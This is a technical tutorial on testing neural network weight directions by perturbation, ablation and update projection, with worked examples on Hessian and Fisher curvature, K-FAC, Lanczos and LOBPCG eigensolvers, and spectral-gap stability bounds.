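# Perturbing and ablating neural networks along directions of high gradient and high curvature

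## Gradient, curvature, and three ways to test a direction

A neural network is a function whose output depends on its input and on a list of adjustable numbers called weights. A small network has thousands of weights and a large language model has billions. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a dataset. For a language model, the loss is usually the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in real text.

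Researchers study trained networks by changing the weights and measuring the effect. Some experiments change many weights at once in fixed proportion, which moves the network along a direction, meaning a unit vector in the space of all its weights or of one weight matrix. A small shift along a few directions seriously damages a trained network, while an equal shift along most others leaves its output almost unchanged. The first and second derivatives of the loss describe this difference.

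### Slope and curvature

The loss L(θ) is a function of θ, the vector of all the weights. The gradient g is the vector of first derivatives of L, one for each weight. If the weights start to move along a unit vector v, the loss changes at the rate gᵀv, and it climbs fastest when v points along the gradient. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, one for each pair of weights. The curvature along v is vᵀHv, the rate at which the slope changes per unit moved along v. For a vector u of any other length, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses uᵀHu/‖u‖², so that the result depends only on the direction of u.

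An eigenvector of the Hessian H is a direction u that the matrix only rescales, so Hu = λu. The eigenvalue λ equals the curvature along u. Because the Hessian is symmetric, its eigenvectors form perpendicular axes, and the curvature along any other unit vector v is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, Σ λᵢ(vᵀuᵢ)². The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are called sharp or dominant directions. Directions with curvature near zero are called flat, a usage that *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) traces to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997).

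Sharp directions are rare. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in trained networks, in which most Hessian eigenvalues are near zero and a few are isolated outliers. A random direction has a small component along nearly every eigenvector, so its curvature is close to the average eigenvalue, far below the outliers.

The gradient and the Hessian together give an estimate of the loss after a displacement δ of the weights, the second-order Taylor expansion:

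L(θ+δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

The linear term gᵀδ comes from the slope. It changes sign when the displacement δ reverses and doubles when the distance doubles. The quadratic term ½δᵀHδ comes from the curvature. It is the same for δ and −δ and quadruples when the distance doubles. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and only the quadratic term remains, so the rise in loss is half the squared distance times the curvature in the direction of δ. Watts and colleagues use this approximation for language models after long pretraining, when the gradient is small. They estimate how much of its earlier ability a model loses when further training moves its weights.

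Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is L = ½(100x² + 0.01y²), with its minimum at x = y = 0. The Hessian has eigenvalue 100 along x and 0.01 along y. Moving 0.1 from the minimum along x raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving the same distance along y raises it by 0.00005, ten thousand times less. But moving 10 along y raises it by ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5 again. A long enough move along a flat direction can raise the loss as much as a short move along a sharp one, so anyone comparing two directions has to move equally far along both, or at least report how far each move went.

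In the same bowl, the direction with the steepest slope can offer little possible gain. At x = 0.01, y = 10, the gradient is 1 along x and 0.1 along y, so it points almost entirely along x. Yet minimizing over x alone would reduce the total loss of 0.505 by only 0.005, while minimizing over y alone would reduce it by 0.5.

### Where the expansion stops holding

The expansion is exact for the bowl. For a real network, it leaves out everything beyond second order. *BARQ* (2026), a paper on storing weights at low precision, gives the standard bound on this error, which is at most a constant times the cube of the distance moved. The constant depends on the third derivative of the loss along the path. Doubling a displacement multiplies the quadratic term by four and this bound by eight. *VisionMX* (2026) points out that pretraining does not guarantee a zero gradient, so dropping the linear term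 can be a mistake. It also notes that many networks contain activation functions with kinks, across which a smooth expansion may no longer apply.

The distance over which the formula is accurate depends on the network and the kind of move. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, trained image classifiers until they hovered around a minimum and then plotted the loss along the gradient. The loss grew more slowly than a quadratic, and the Taylor formula held only in a very small region. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, got a more favourable result with a language model of 150 million parameters. At regular checkpoints they replaced the true loss with a quadratic one, continued training on the replacement, and evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss. From a checkpoint 10% of the way through training, the quadratic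 version matched the real decrease in loss to within a tenth for at most 0.3% of the training budget. From the 90% checkpoint, it did so for 8.4 to 10% of the budget, depending on the batch size.

These two findings are compatible because one concerns a straight line up a steep slope and the other concerns the path an optimiser takes late in training. Neither gives a safe radius for an experiment that moves the weights elsewhere. Meterez and colleagues also used the Gauss–Newton matrix, a part of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues, although the full Hessian of their model has some. Along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, the loss curves downwards. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model of 120 billion parameters on a sample of Wikipedia text and found very large negative ones, so the model is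 not at a minimum of the loss on that text. The estimate is rough because it rests on ten iterations of the numerical method, but it is a reason not to assume that a large trained model is at a minimum.

A prediction can be bad because the Hessian was poorly approximated, even when the expansion itself holds. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, rounded the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, to 4 bits each. The loss rose by 0.1, but the linear and quadratic terms they had computed added up to less than 0.001. They argued that rounding had moved the weights too far for a local formula to work. But when they moved the weights only a tenth of the way, the loss rose by 0.001, a hundredth as much, which is how a quadratic term scales. Their gradient term plus a quadratic term of about 0.1 at full distance fits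 the whole series of measurements to within roughly 10%. The error came from their substitute for the Hessian, which gave a quadratic term that had the wrong sign and was more than a thousand times too small.

A minimal version of this check is to halve the displacement, which should cut the rise in loss to a quarter. If it doesn't, either the gradient still contributes to the change in loss or the displacement is too large for the quadratic approximation to hold.

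### Perturbation, ablation and update projection

Three interventions use directions in weight space, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

A perturbation adds a chosen multiple ε of a direction v to the weights θ, giving θ + εv. The experimenter usually tries several sizes of ε, with both signs, to learn how sensitive the network is to movement along v near its current weights. For small ε, this measures slope and curvature along v.

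An ablation removes the component of the weights θ along a unit vector v. It replaces θ with θ − vvᵀθ, which sets the component's size, vᵀθ, to zero. This tests whether the trained network depends on that component. For several perpendicular unit vectors, collected as the columns of a matrix V, the formula becomes θ − VVᵀθ. Setting a single weight to zero is the special case in which v lies along one coordinate axis.

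An ablation is a perturbation with ε = −vᵀθ, so the weights determine how far the network moves, and the distance can be long. Suppose the minimum of the two-weight bowl were at x = 0.1, y = 10 instead of at the origin. Ablating x would move the weights by 0.1 and raise the loss by 0.5. Ablating y would raise the loss by the same amount, although the curvature along y is ten thousand times lower, because it would move the weights by 10. Small perturbations and ablations can also differ in real networks. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) reports a case in which small shifts were harmless but removal was ruinous. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) takes much the same view of ablating activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes from an input. It treats each ablation as one point on a scale of doses, with the size of the dose determined by the data.

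An update projection restricts how the weights change in further training, without first altering the learned weights. An ordinary training step is θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. With P = VVᵀ, the experimenter either keeps only the part of the step inside the chosen directions, θ − ηPg, or removes that part, θ − η(I − P)g, where I is the identity matrix. The result shows whether further learning needs those directions, but not whether the network relies on what it has already stored there. In the original bowl, starting from x = 0.01, y = 10, training along x alone can lower the loss only from 0.505 to 0.5, although x accounts for nearly the whole gradient at the start. Training along y alone lowers the loss to 0.005.

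### Loss, output distribution and accuracy

We can measure the effect of any of these interventions in at least three ways, and the results can disagree. The loss measures how well the network's predictions fit the data, the KL divergence measures how much its predictions have changed, and task accuracy is the fraction of answers that are correct. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) distinguishes capability measures, such as accuracy and perplexity (the exponential of the loss), from distance measures, such as KL divergence.

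If p is the distribution over next tokens before the change and q the distribution after it, the KL divergence at one position in a text is Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over all tokens v. Experimenters average this over positions. The average is zero when the two distributions agree at every position and positive otherwise. The loss, however, can fall below its starting value, and an edit that improves some predictions and worsens others can leave the average loss unchanged even as the KL divergence grows.

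*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) relates KL divergence to the flip rate, the share of positions at which the model's top-ranked token changes. KL divergence is at its minimum when the model's output is unchanged, so it has no linear term and grows as the square of a small shift. The change in the gap between the top two tokens is proportional to the shift, and so is the flip rate. The flip rate therefore grows roughly as the square root of KL divergence, and an edit with a quarter of the divergence still causes about half the flips. Across 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 language models, this relationship held up to a divergence of about 0.25 nats. The constant of proportionality varied fourfold between models and texts, so the same KL divergence can correspond to different flip rates in different settings.

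Divergence and flip rate don't determine how accuracy changes. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Google's Gemma-3-4B. Both produced a divergence of 0.10 nats on grade-school math problems and nearly the same flip rate. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda, a method that also accounts for the size of each weight's inputs, raised it by 4.8 points.

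Accuracy can also stay constant while a model's output changes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved several large models along random directions and tested them on benchmarks where each answer is scored as right or wrong. The scores stayed level over a range of distances and then collapsed. Measures based on the models' output probabilities changed smoothly along similar paths, and while the scores were level, the models often constructed their sentences differently but reached the same correct answer. A level accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that the loss has little curvature, as measured by the Hessian, along that direction.

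### Why interpretability researchers run these tests

Interpretability researchers want to know which parts of a network's weights carry a behaviour. A loss curve shows that a model has learned something, but not where in the weights the skill is stored or whether other skills use the same weights. One such behaviour is reciting memorised text. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly the whole book. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an attempt to separate such recitation from reasoning. The researchers measured the curvature of a loss averaged over many texts. A direction that many texts rely on has noticeable curvature in this average, while one that serves only a few memorised passages looks nearly flat, because disturbing it changes the loss on very few examples. They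 then removed the flat components and tested which abilities suffered. Flatness depends on the loss and the data, so a direction that looks flat in the average has high curvature in the loss on a single memorised passage that relies on it.

Perturbing a model along a direction tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablating the direction tests whether the behaviour survives without it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ran both tests on a language model's activations, starting with perturbation. Projecting out the fitted direction eliminated most instances of the behaviour, leaving 9 in one half of the test and 5 in the other. Projecting out a random direction left the behaviour in place, though it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers in those halves, respectively.

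When some of the behaviour remains after a direction is ablated, the reason is hard to determine. The direction may carry only part of the behaviour, or other parts of the network may compensate for its removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes cases of this self-repair, in which later components respond differently once an earlier one is removed, so the ablation understates the earlier component's importance.

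## Choosing and computing the directions

The "dominant direction" of a network has several meanings, so two experimenters can both perturb along it and get opposite results. For example, in the two-weight loss L = ½(100x² + 0.01y²), the dominant eigenvector of the Hessian points along x, the steep axis. But once gradient descent has brought x close to zero, nearly every further update goes along y, so the dominant direction of recent training is y, the flat axis.

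### Candidate directions and what they measure

The simplest choice is the gradient scaled to unit length, g/‖g‖, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest on the examples and labels used to compute it. It is a poor choice near a minimum, because the average gradient is close to zero and the gradient of a small batch is mostly sampling noise.

The Hessian of the loss also depends on the labels, but only in part. Let f be the network's outputs before they become probabilities (the logits), J the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the weights, and ℓ the loss on one example. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, split the Hessian into two terms:

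H = E[JᵀSJ] + E[Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ]

Here E is the average over examples, and S is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. The term E[JᵀSJ] is the Gauss–Newton matrix. For the usual cross-entropy loss, S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. S therefore doesn't depend on the labels, and the Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The labels enter the Hessian through ∂ℓ/∂fₖ, which is the predicted probability of answer k, minus 1 if k is correct. The Hessian's negative eigenvalues come from the term in which this factor multiplies ∇²fₖ, the curvature of output k, which can have either sign.

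The Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix are nearly equal when the network predicts every training example almost perfectly, because each ∂ℓ/∂fₖ is then near zero. A minimum of the training loss doesn't guarantee this, since only the average gradient has to be zero there. Hong and colleagues add that with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, the two matrices agree within each layer but can differ in the terms that involve weights from two different layers.

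The Fisher information matrix is F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ], with the label y drawn from the model's predictions. For cross-entropy it equals the Gauss–Newton matrix. It is also the Hessian of the KL divergence between the original and perturbed outputs, taken at the starting weights, so vᵀFv measures how quickly the output distribution changes along v.

Using the dataset's labels instead of sampled ones gives what *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) calls the empirical Fisher. Suppose a two-class model gives one answer a probability of 0.99. With sampled labels, the mean squared gradient at the output is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. With the dataset's label, the squared gradient is 0.0001 if the label is the favoured answer and 0.98 if it is the other, which is about a hundred times smaller or larger. The empirical Fisher therefore gives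 most weight to examples that the model gets wrong.

A loss can also do without labels altogether. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, use a function-matching loss:

M(θ) = ½E‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

This is half the average squared change in the outputs since the starting weights θ₀. At θ₀ its gradient is zero and its Hessian is exactly E[JᵀJ]. That matrix has no negative eigenvalues, since vᵀJᵀJv is the squared length of Jv. It measures only output drift and differs from the Fisher matrix only by the factor S. A direction that adds the same constant to every logit has positive curvature under M but zero Fisher curvature, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

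Huang and colleagues compared the function-matching loss with the task loss on four recurrent networks of 4,611 weights, trained to remember three bits. The Hessian of the task loss had several hundred negative eigenvalues in each network, and some gradient remained after training. They then took 300 steps along the flat direction in which the task loss rose fastest, making small corrections after each step. The task loss rose about tenfold when they used it to define flatness, almost entirely because of the remaining gradient, but stayed within 10% of its starting value when they used the function-matching loss instead.

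Individual predictions can also change while the average loss stays constant. In an image classifier with 22 million weights, Huang and colleagues altered the internal representations by a fixed amount while holding different quantities constant on 512 images. The classifier kept 99.6% of its original predictions when they held all the logits constant, 91.6% when they held the loss on each image constant, and 83.1% when they held only the mean loss constant.

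Another candidate is the covariance of the per-example gradients, C = (1/N)Σ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ − ggᵀ, which measures how much gradients vary between examples along each direction, and therefore where the noise in training is largest. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) explain in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* why C should not be treated as proportional to the Hessian H, although researchers have often done so. Doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples C, so the constant of proportionality would depend on the arbitrary scale of the loss. The usual argument for proportionality also requires the model's predicted probabilities to match the true label distribution. When each training input has one fixed label, the model would have to assign a probability of exactly 1 to every correct label, which no finite weights achieve.

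C and the Hessian H have nearly the same eigenvectors. In an image classifier, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.066 between the components of C along different Hessian eigenvectors, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation. Within a single fully connected layer, the variance of the gradient along an eigenvector grew as a power of the curvature along it. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. With an exponent of 1.4, a hundredfold difference in curvature becomes a 630-fold difference in gradient variance, so C separates sharp and flat directions more than H does. The exponent also varies from layer to layer, so C and H can rank directions from different layers differently.

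The Gram matrix of recent updates gives directions in weight space without using the loss. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) stacks n successive changes in the weights as the rows of a matrix X and computes XXᵀ, an n × n table of their dot products. If u is a unit eigenvector of this table with eigenvalue σ², then Xᵀu/σ is a unit direction in weight space, and σ² is the sum of the squared components of the n changes along it. The direction with the largest σ² is the main update direction. The network moved most along this direction during those updates, but it need not be sensitive to perturbations along it.

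Storing ten changes to a model of 124 million weights takes about 5 GB at 32 bits per number, and finding the eigenvectors of a 10 × 10 table takes almost no computation. Xu also tried storing only 100 random projections of each change, which shifted the ratio between the second and third singular values by 7.4% on average. The projections are enough to monitor such ratios, but perturbing the network along the direction itself still requires the full changes to form Xᵀu.

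### Why the main update direction can be flat

Suppose the loss is a quadratic, L = ½Σhᵢθᵢ², where hᵢ is the curvature along axis i. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies θᵢ by 1 − ηhᵢ. The update at step t, counting from zero, is therefore

−ηhᵢ(1 − ηhᵢ)ᵗ θᵢ(0)

The factor hᵢ makes the early updates large along steep directions, but the factor (1 − ηhᵢ)ᵗ soon shrinks them to almost nothing because the weight has reached the bottom. In the bowl with η = 0.005 and a starting point of x = y = 1, x moves by 0.999 over the first ten steps and y by only 0.0005. Over steps 21 to 30, y again moves by 0.0005, but x moves by about 0.000001. The main update direction is x in the early window and y in the later one, although the Hessian has not changed.

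Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, derives a more specific rule, in which the strength of motion along a direction (the singular value σ) scales as 1/√h. The quadratic shows where this comes from. Let cᵢ be the component of the gradient along axis i at the start of a window of n steps. It decays roughly as e^(−ηhᵢt), so the squared updates add up to

σᵢ² ≈ η²cᵢ² (1 − e^(−2ηhᵢn)) / (1 − e^(−2ηhᵢ))

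If the window is long enough for the motion to die out (ηhᵢn much larger than 1) and ηhᵢ is still small, this becomes σᵢ ≈ |cᵢ|√(η/2hᵢ). That is the 1/√h rule if cᵢ is about the same for every direction. If ηhᵢn is much smaller than 1, then σᵢ ≈ η|cᵢ|√n, which doesn't depend on the curvature.

Equal gradient components are a strong assumption. On a quadratic loss, cᵢ = hᵢθᵢ, so equal components require the flat weights to start much farther from the minimum than the steep ones. If all weights start the window equally far from the minimum, the same formula gives σ proportional to √h, the opposite trend. If each direction contributes equally to the loss, σ does not depend on h.

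Xu puts the boundary between the two regimes at a curvature of 1/(ηn), which is 100 for a 51-million-parameter model with η = 0.001 and n = 10. Only two or three Hessian eigenvalues exceed it. This assumes a window of ten training steps, but in the companion experiments on a model of that size, the window consisted of ten differences between checkpoints 200 steps apart. It therefore covered 2,000 steps, and the boundary would be nearer 0.5. Xu also describes the strongest update directions inconsistently, first as aligned with the top Hessian eigenvectors and later, in a derivation, as the low-curvature directions.

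The 1/√h rule is therefore a hypothesis to test. The test takes little compute, because once the main update direction v is known, computing its curvature vᵀHv requires only one Hessian-vector product.

### Multiplying by a Hessian too large to store

The Hessian H of a network with D weights has D² entries. For the 22-million-weight image classifier, Huang and colleagues estimate that storing it would take 1.9 petabytes. The standard methods avoid this because they need only products Hv of the Hessian with a vector v. Automatic differentiation computes Hv as the gradient of the number gᵀv, where g is the gradient and v is held constant. This takes roughly as much computation as one ordinary gradient.

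For models spread over many processors, *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* uses two gradients instead:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Each processor shifts its own share of the weights, so no processor has to gather the whole model to do this. On one node, computing one product for a 32-billion-parameter model took about 9 seconds with a batch of 64 sequences.

The step ε must be small enough that the gradient changes linearly, but large enough that the change exceeds rounding error. Based on an error analysis, the paper recommends 10⁻³ to 10⁻² for 32-bit arithmetic. But in its tests on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, isolated large eigenvalues appeared only for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

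Rounding of the weights themselves may explain the failure at 10⁻⁵. A unit vector over D weights has entries of about 1/√D, so in this model a step of 10⁻⁵ changes a typical weight by 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.02 are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so most of the change is lost to rounding. The estimate for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model used ε = 10⁻⁴, which changes each weight by even less, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is another reason to treat the large negative eigenvalues found for that model as provisional. An experimenter can detect the problem by subtracting the original weights from the shifted ones and comparing the difference with εv.

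### From products to eigenvectors

Power iteration finds the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. It starts from a random unit vector v, replaces v with Hv/‖Hv‖, and repeats. Multiplying by H scales the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component along the dominant eigenvector grows relative to the others. In the bowl, a start halfway between the axes becomes (1, 0.0001) after one round. Convergence is slow when the top eigenvalues are close. With eigenvalues of 10 and 9, the second component shrinks by only a tenth per round relative to the first, and takes 44 rounds to fall to 1% of its initial relative size. The method keeps only a few vectors of length D in memory. Repeating the process while projecting out the eigenvectors already found gives the next one.

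Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. If it is negative, running the iteration again on H + cI, with a large enough c, finds the most positive eigenvalue of H, because adding cI raises every eigenvalue by c without changing the eigenvectors. The length of Hv − λv, divided by |λ|, measures how close the computed vector v is to a true eigenvector.

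The Lanczos algorithm uses the products more efficiently, because it combines all of them instead of keeping only the latest. From a random unit vector q₁ it builds a sequence of perpendicular unit vectors:

1. Compute Hqₖ and αₖ = qₖᵀHqₖ.
2. Subtract αₖqₖ and βₖqₖ₋₁ from Hqₖ, with β₁ = 0.
3. Call the length of what remains βₖ₊₁, and divide by it to get qₖ₊₁.

After m rounds, α and β form a small m × m matrix, with the α values on the diagonal and the β values on the diagonals directly above and below it. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of H. If s is an eigenvector of the small matrix, Σsₖqₖ approximates an eigenvector of H.

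Because of rounding errors, the vectors gradually stop being perpendicular, and the algorithm then produces "ghosts", extra copies of eigenvalues it has already found. A ghost could be mistaken for a second dominant direction. Subtracting from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones prevents this, but it requires storing those vectors. For a model with 7 billion weights, each vector takes 14 GB at 16 bits per number. The extra arithmetic is minor, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* measured an overhead of 1.3% to 1.8% beyond the Hessian products. In the same paper, storing the vectors at 16 bits barely changed the spectrum for Pythia-160M.

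To find the flattest directions, Huang and colleagues use an eigensolver called LOBPCG (locally optimal block preconditioned conjugate gradient). It keeps a block of k perpendicular vectors and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the curvature along them, combining the current vectors, the previous ones and the errors Hv − (vᵀHv)v. LOBPCG computes the lowest eigenvalues, which are the ones nearest zero on the function-matching Hessian but the most negative ones on an ordinary loss Hessian.

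With k = 64, LOBPCG took 39 seconds on the 4,611-weight network, while a full decomposition of the stored matrix took 10. A full decomposition was impossible on the 22-million-weight classifier, but LOBPCG needed only 5.6 GB of memory and about a second per matrix-vector product. When thousands of eigenvalues lie near zero, the individual vectors LOBPCG returns are somewhat arbitrary, and only the subspace they span has a clear meaning. Someone who needs just one fairly flat direction can take a random vector and remove its components along the sharp eigenvectors.

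### K-FAC

Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, or K-FAC, is a cheaper method that James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015. It treats each weight matrix W separately. Let a be the input to the layer and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output Wa. For a single example, the gradient with respect to W is exactly the outer product gaᵀ, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes. Written out row by row as a vector, it is g⊗a, the list of all products gᵢaⱼ. The exact Fisher matrix for W is therefore E[ggᵀ⊗aaᵀ]. K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

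F_W ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ] = G ⊗ A

The two sides are equal if g and a are statistically independent. Papers that flatten the matrix column by column put A first, and mixing the two conventions gives the wrong directions.

The eigenvectors now come from two small matrices, G and A. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then uvᵀ is a direction in the space of W with estimated curvature λμ. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 has 45 million entries. Storing its exact Fisher matrix at 32 bits per entry would take about 8 petabytes, while storing G and A takes about 0.55 GB in total.

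Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter language model in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's study of memorised text. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model, recorded a and g at each position for its feed-forward matrices, and averaged the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ. They then computed the eigenvectors of both averages and ranked every pair by λμ.

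A small example shows how the independence assumption can fail. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the data has two equally common cases. In the first, a = (2, 0) and g = (1, 0). In the second, a = (0, 1) and g = (0, 3). Then A is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, and G is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 4.5. For the weight from input j to output i, K-FAC multiplies the average of gᵢ² by the average of aⱼ², while the exact value is the average of gᵢ²aⱼ².

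| Weight | Exact curvature | K-FAC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| input 1 → output 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| input 2 → output 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| input 1 → output 2 | 0 | 4.5 × 2 = 9 |
| input 2 → output 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 |

K-FAC ranks the weight from input 1 to output 2 as the sharpest, although it is exactly flat. Input 1 and the gradient at output 2 are both large on average, but never in the same case. If each input had occurred equally often with each gradient, K-FAC's estimate of 9 would have been correct.

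A variant called EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of K-FAC but measures the mean squared gradient along each one directly. In the example, this recovers the exact column. Hong and colleagues tested the approximations on small networks that classify 8 × 8 images of digits, and found that wrong eigenvalues accounted for most of K-FAC's error. EK-FAC corrects the ranking but keeps the same directions, so it cannot find the true eigenvectors if they are not of the form uvᵀ.

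K-FAC's approximation of the Fisher matrix is one of three sources of error. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) lists the other two as using the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian and using a quadratic in place of the true loss. The code may also have bugs. K-FAC is exact for a single data point, which allows a quick test of the code, and *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) provides fuller test cases.

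### Choices that change the answer

**Data sample.** *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* found that using thirty times as much text hardly changed the distribution of eigenvalues on Pythia-160M. However, two samples can give the same eigenvalues with different eigenvectors. One can check the eigenvectors directly by computing the top k on each half of the data, putting them in the columns of V₁ and V₂, and calculating ‖V₁ᵀV₂‖²/k, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and about k/D if they are unrelated. The same comparison between two kinds of text shows whether a direction is specific to one of them.

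Descriptions of K-FAC experiments do not always make clear whether g was computed from sampled or true labels. Merullo and colleagues describe their gradients in one place as using the loss over the model's distribution, and in another as using next-token cross-entropy, which normally means the true next token. Running the backward pass with each kind of label on the same inputs shows whether the choice affects the ranking of directions.

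**Numerical precision.** Halving or doubling ε should leave Hv almost unchanged. A second check is to compare uᵀHv with vᵀHu for two random vectors u and v. The Hessian is symmetric, so any difference is numerical error.

K-FAC ignores the curvature terms that link different layers. This doesn't affect an experiment that changes only one layer, because the curvature along that change depends only on that layer's part of the Hessian. The missing terms can matter a lot when several layers change together. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* multiplied the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model by a random vector, with and without the cross-layer terms. Leaving them out gave a relative error of 0.94 and a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the full result. The model has 28 layers, so the cross-layer terms could each be weak and still add up to an error this large.

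In the same paper, a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model gave a relative error of 1.21 and a cosine near zero. Cross-layer terms alone do not easily explain this, because the within-layer product is part of the full product, so the two should be positively correlated for a random vector. Numerical error could produce such a result, and repeating the test with another ε would help check for it.

The list of included weights also needs checking. Xu's 51-million-parameter model has an update vector with 163 million entries, so it must contain something besides one copy of each parameter. Stored constants would be harmless, since they never change, but a matrix that serves as both input and output embedding would count twice. For the 124-million-parameter model, Xu removed both the constants and the duplicate matrix. Comparing the number of entries with the parameter count catches such errors,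 and adding up a direction's squared entries layer by layer shows whether a few layers account for most of the total. The result also depends on how the weights are scaled, because rescaling can change which directions count as flat without changing what the network computes.

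## Checking for a spectral gap

The spectral gap is the distance between the Hessian's top eigenvalue and the next one. When the gap is small, a slight change to the Hessian from a different sample of text, rounding error or a few more training steps might turn the top eigenvector in a very different direction. An eigensolver returns a direction however small the gap is, and an experiment along an unstable direction is hard to repeat, so the gap is worth checking first.

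### How far an eigenvector can turn

Suppose a small disturbance Δ changes a symmetric matrix H into H + Δ. Let H have eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and eigenvectors u₁, u₂, and so on. To a first approximation, the top eigenvector u₁ picks up a component along each other eigenvector uᵢ of

uᵢᵀΔu₁ / (λ₁ − λᵢ)

The closer two eigenvalues are, the more a given disturbance mixes their eigenvectors.

Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved a bound of this kind in 1970 that also covers larger disturbances. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, gave a version that is easier to apply:

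sin φ ≤ 2‖Δ‖ / gap

Here φ is the angle between the old and new eigenvectors, ‖Δ‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of Δ, and the gap is the distance from the old eigenvector's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue of H. The classic form has no factor of 2, but its gap is the distance from the old eigenvalue to the neighbouring eigenvalues of the disturbed matrix, so it requires the eigenvalues of both matrices.

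The effect can be calculated exactly for a 2×2 matrix. If the diagonal entries are a and b and both off-diagonal entries are c, the top eigenvector makes an angle φ with the first axis, where tan 2φ = 2c/(a − b). With eigenvalues 1 and 0.9 on the diagonal, a disturbance of c = 0.05 gives tan 2φ = 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the eigenvector turns by 22.5 degrees. With eigenvalues 10 and 0.9, the same disturbance gives tan 2φ = 0.1/9.1, and the eigenvector turns by 0.3 degrees. The bound in the first case is sin φ ≤ 1, which allows any angle. In the second case it is 0.6 degrees, twice the true angle.

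The eigenvectors turn by 22.5 degrees, but the eigenvalues move only from 1 and 0.9 to about 1.02 and 0.88, so a researcher who compared just the spectra would see little difference.

For a real network, Δ could be the difference between the Hessians H₁ and H₂ computed on two samples of data. Power iteration with the product H₁v − H₂v gives the size of Δ. The bound covers the worst case, so the eigenvector may be stable even when the bound is above 1. In that case, only a direct comparison of the two Hessians' eigenvectors can show whether it is stable.

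When the gap is small, one can test the whole subspace instead of a single vector. Suppose the matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 0.9 has a third eigenvalue of 0.01. A disturbance that mixes only the top two eigenvectors does not move the plane they span. For a general disturbance, Yu and colleagues' bound for a d-dimensional subspace replaces 2‖Δ‖ with 2√d‖Δ‖ and uses the gap between the subspace's eigenvalues and the rest. Here that gap is 0.89, so a disturbance of size 0.05 can tilt the plane by at most about 9 degrees.

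The test should then use quantities that don't depend on which basis of the subspace the solver returns. One option is to ablate the full projection VVᵀθ. Another is to perturb the network along many random unit vectors in the subspace, whose average curvature equals the mean of the subspace's eigenvalues.

### Spectra of trained networks

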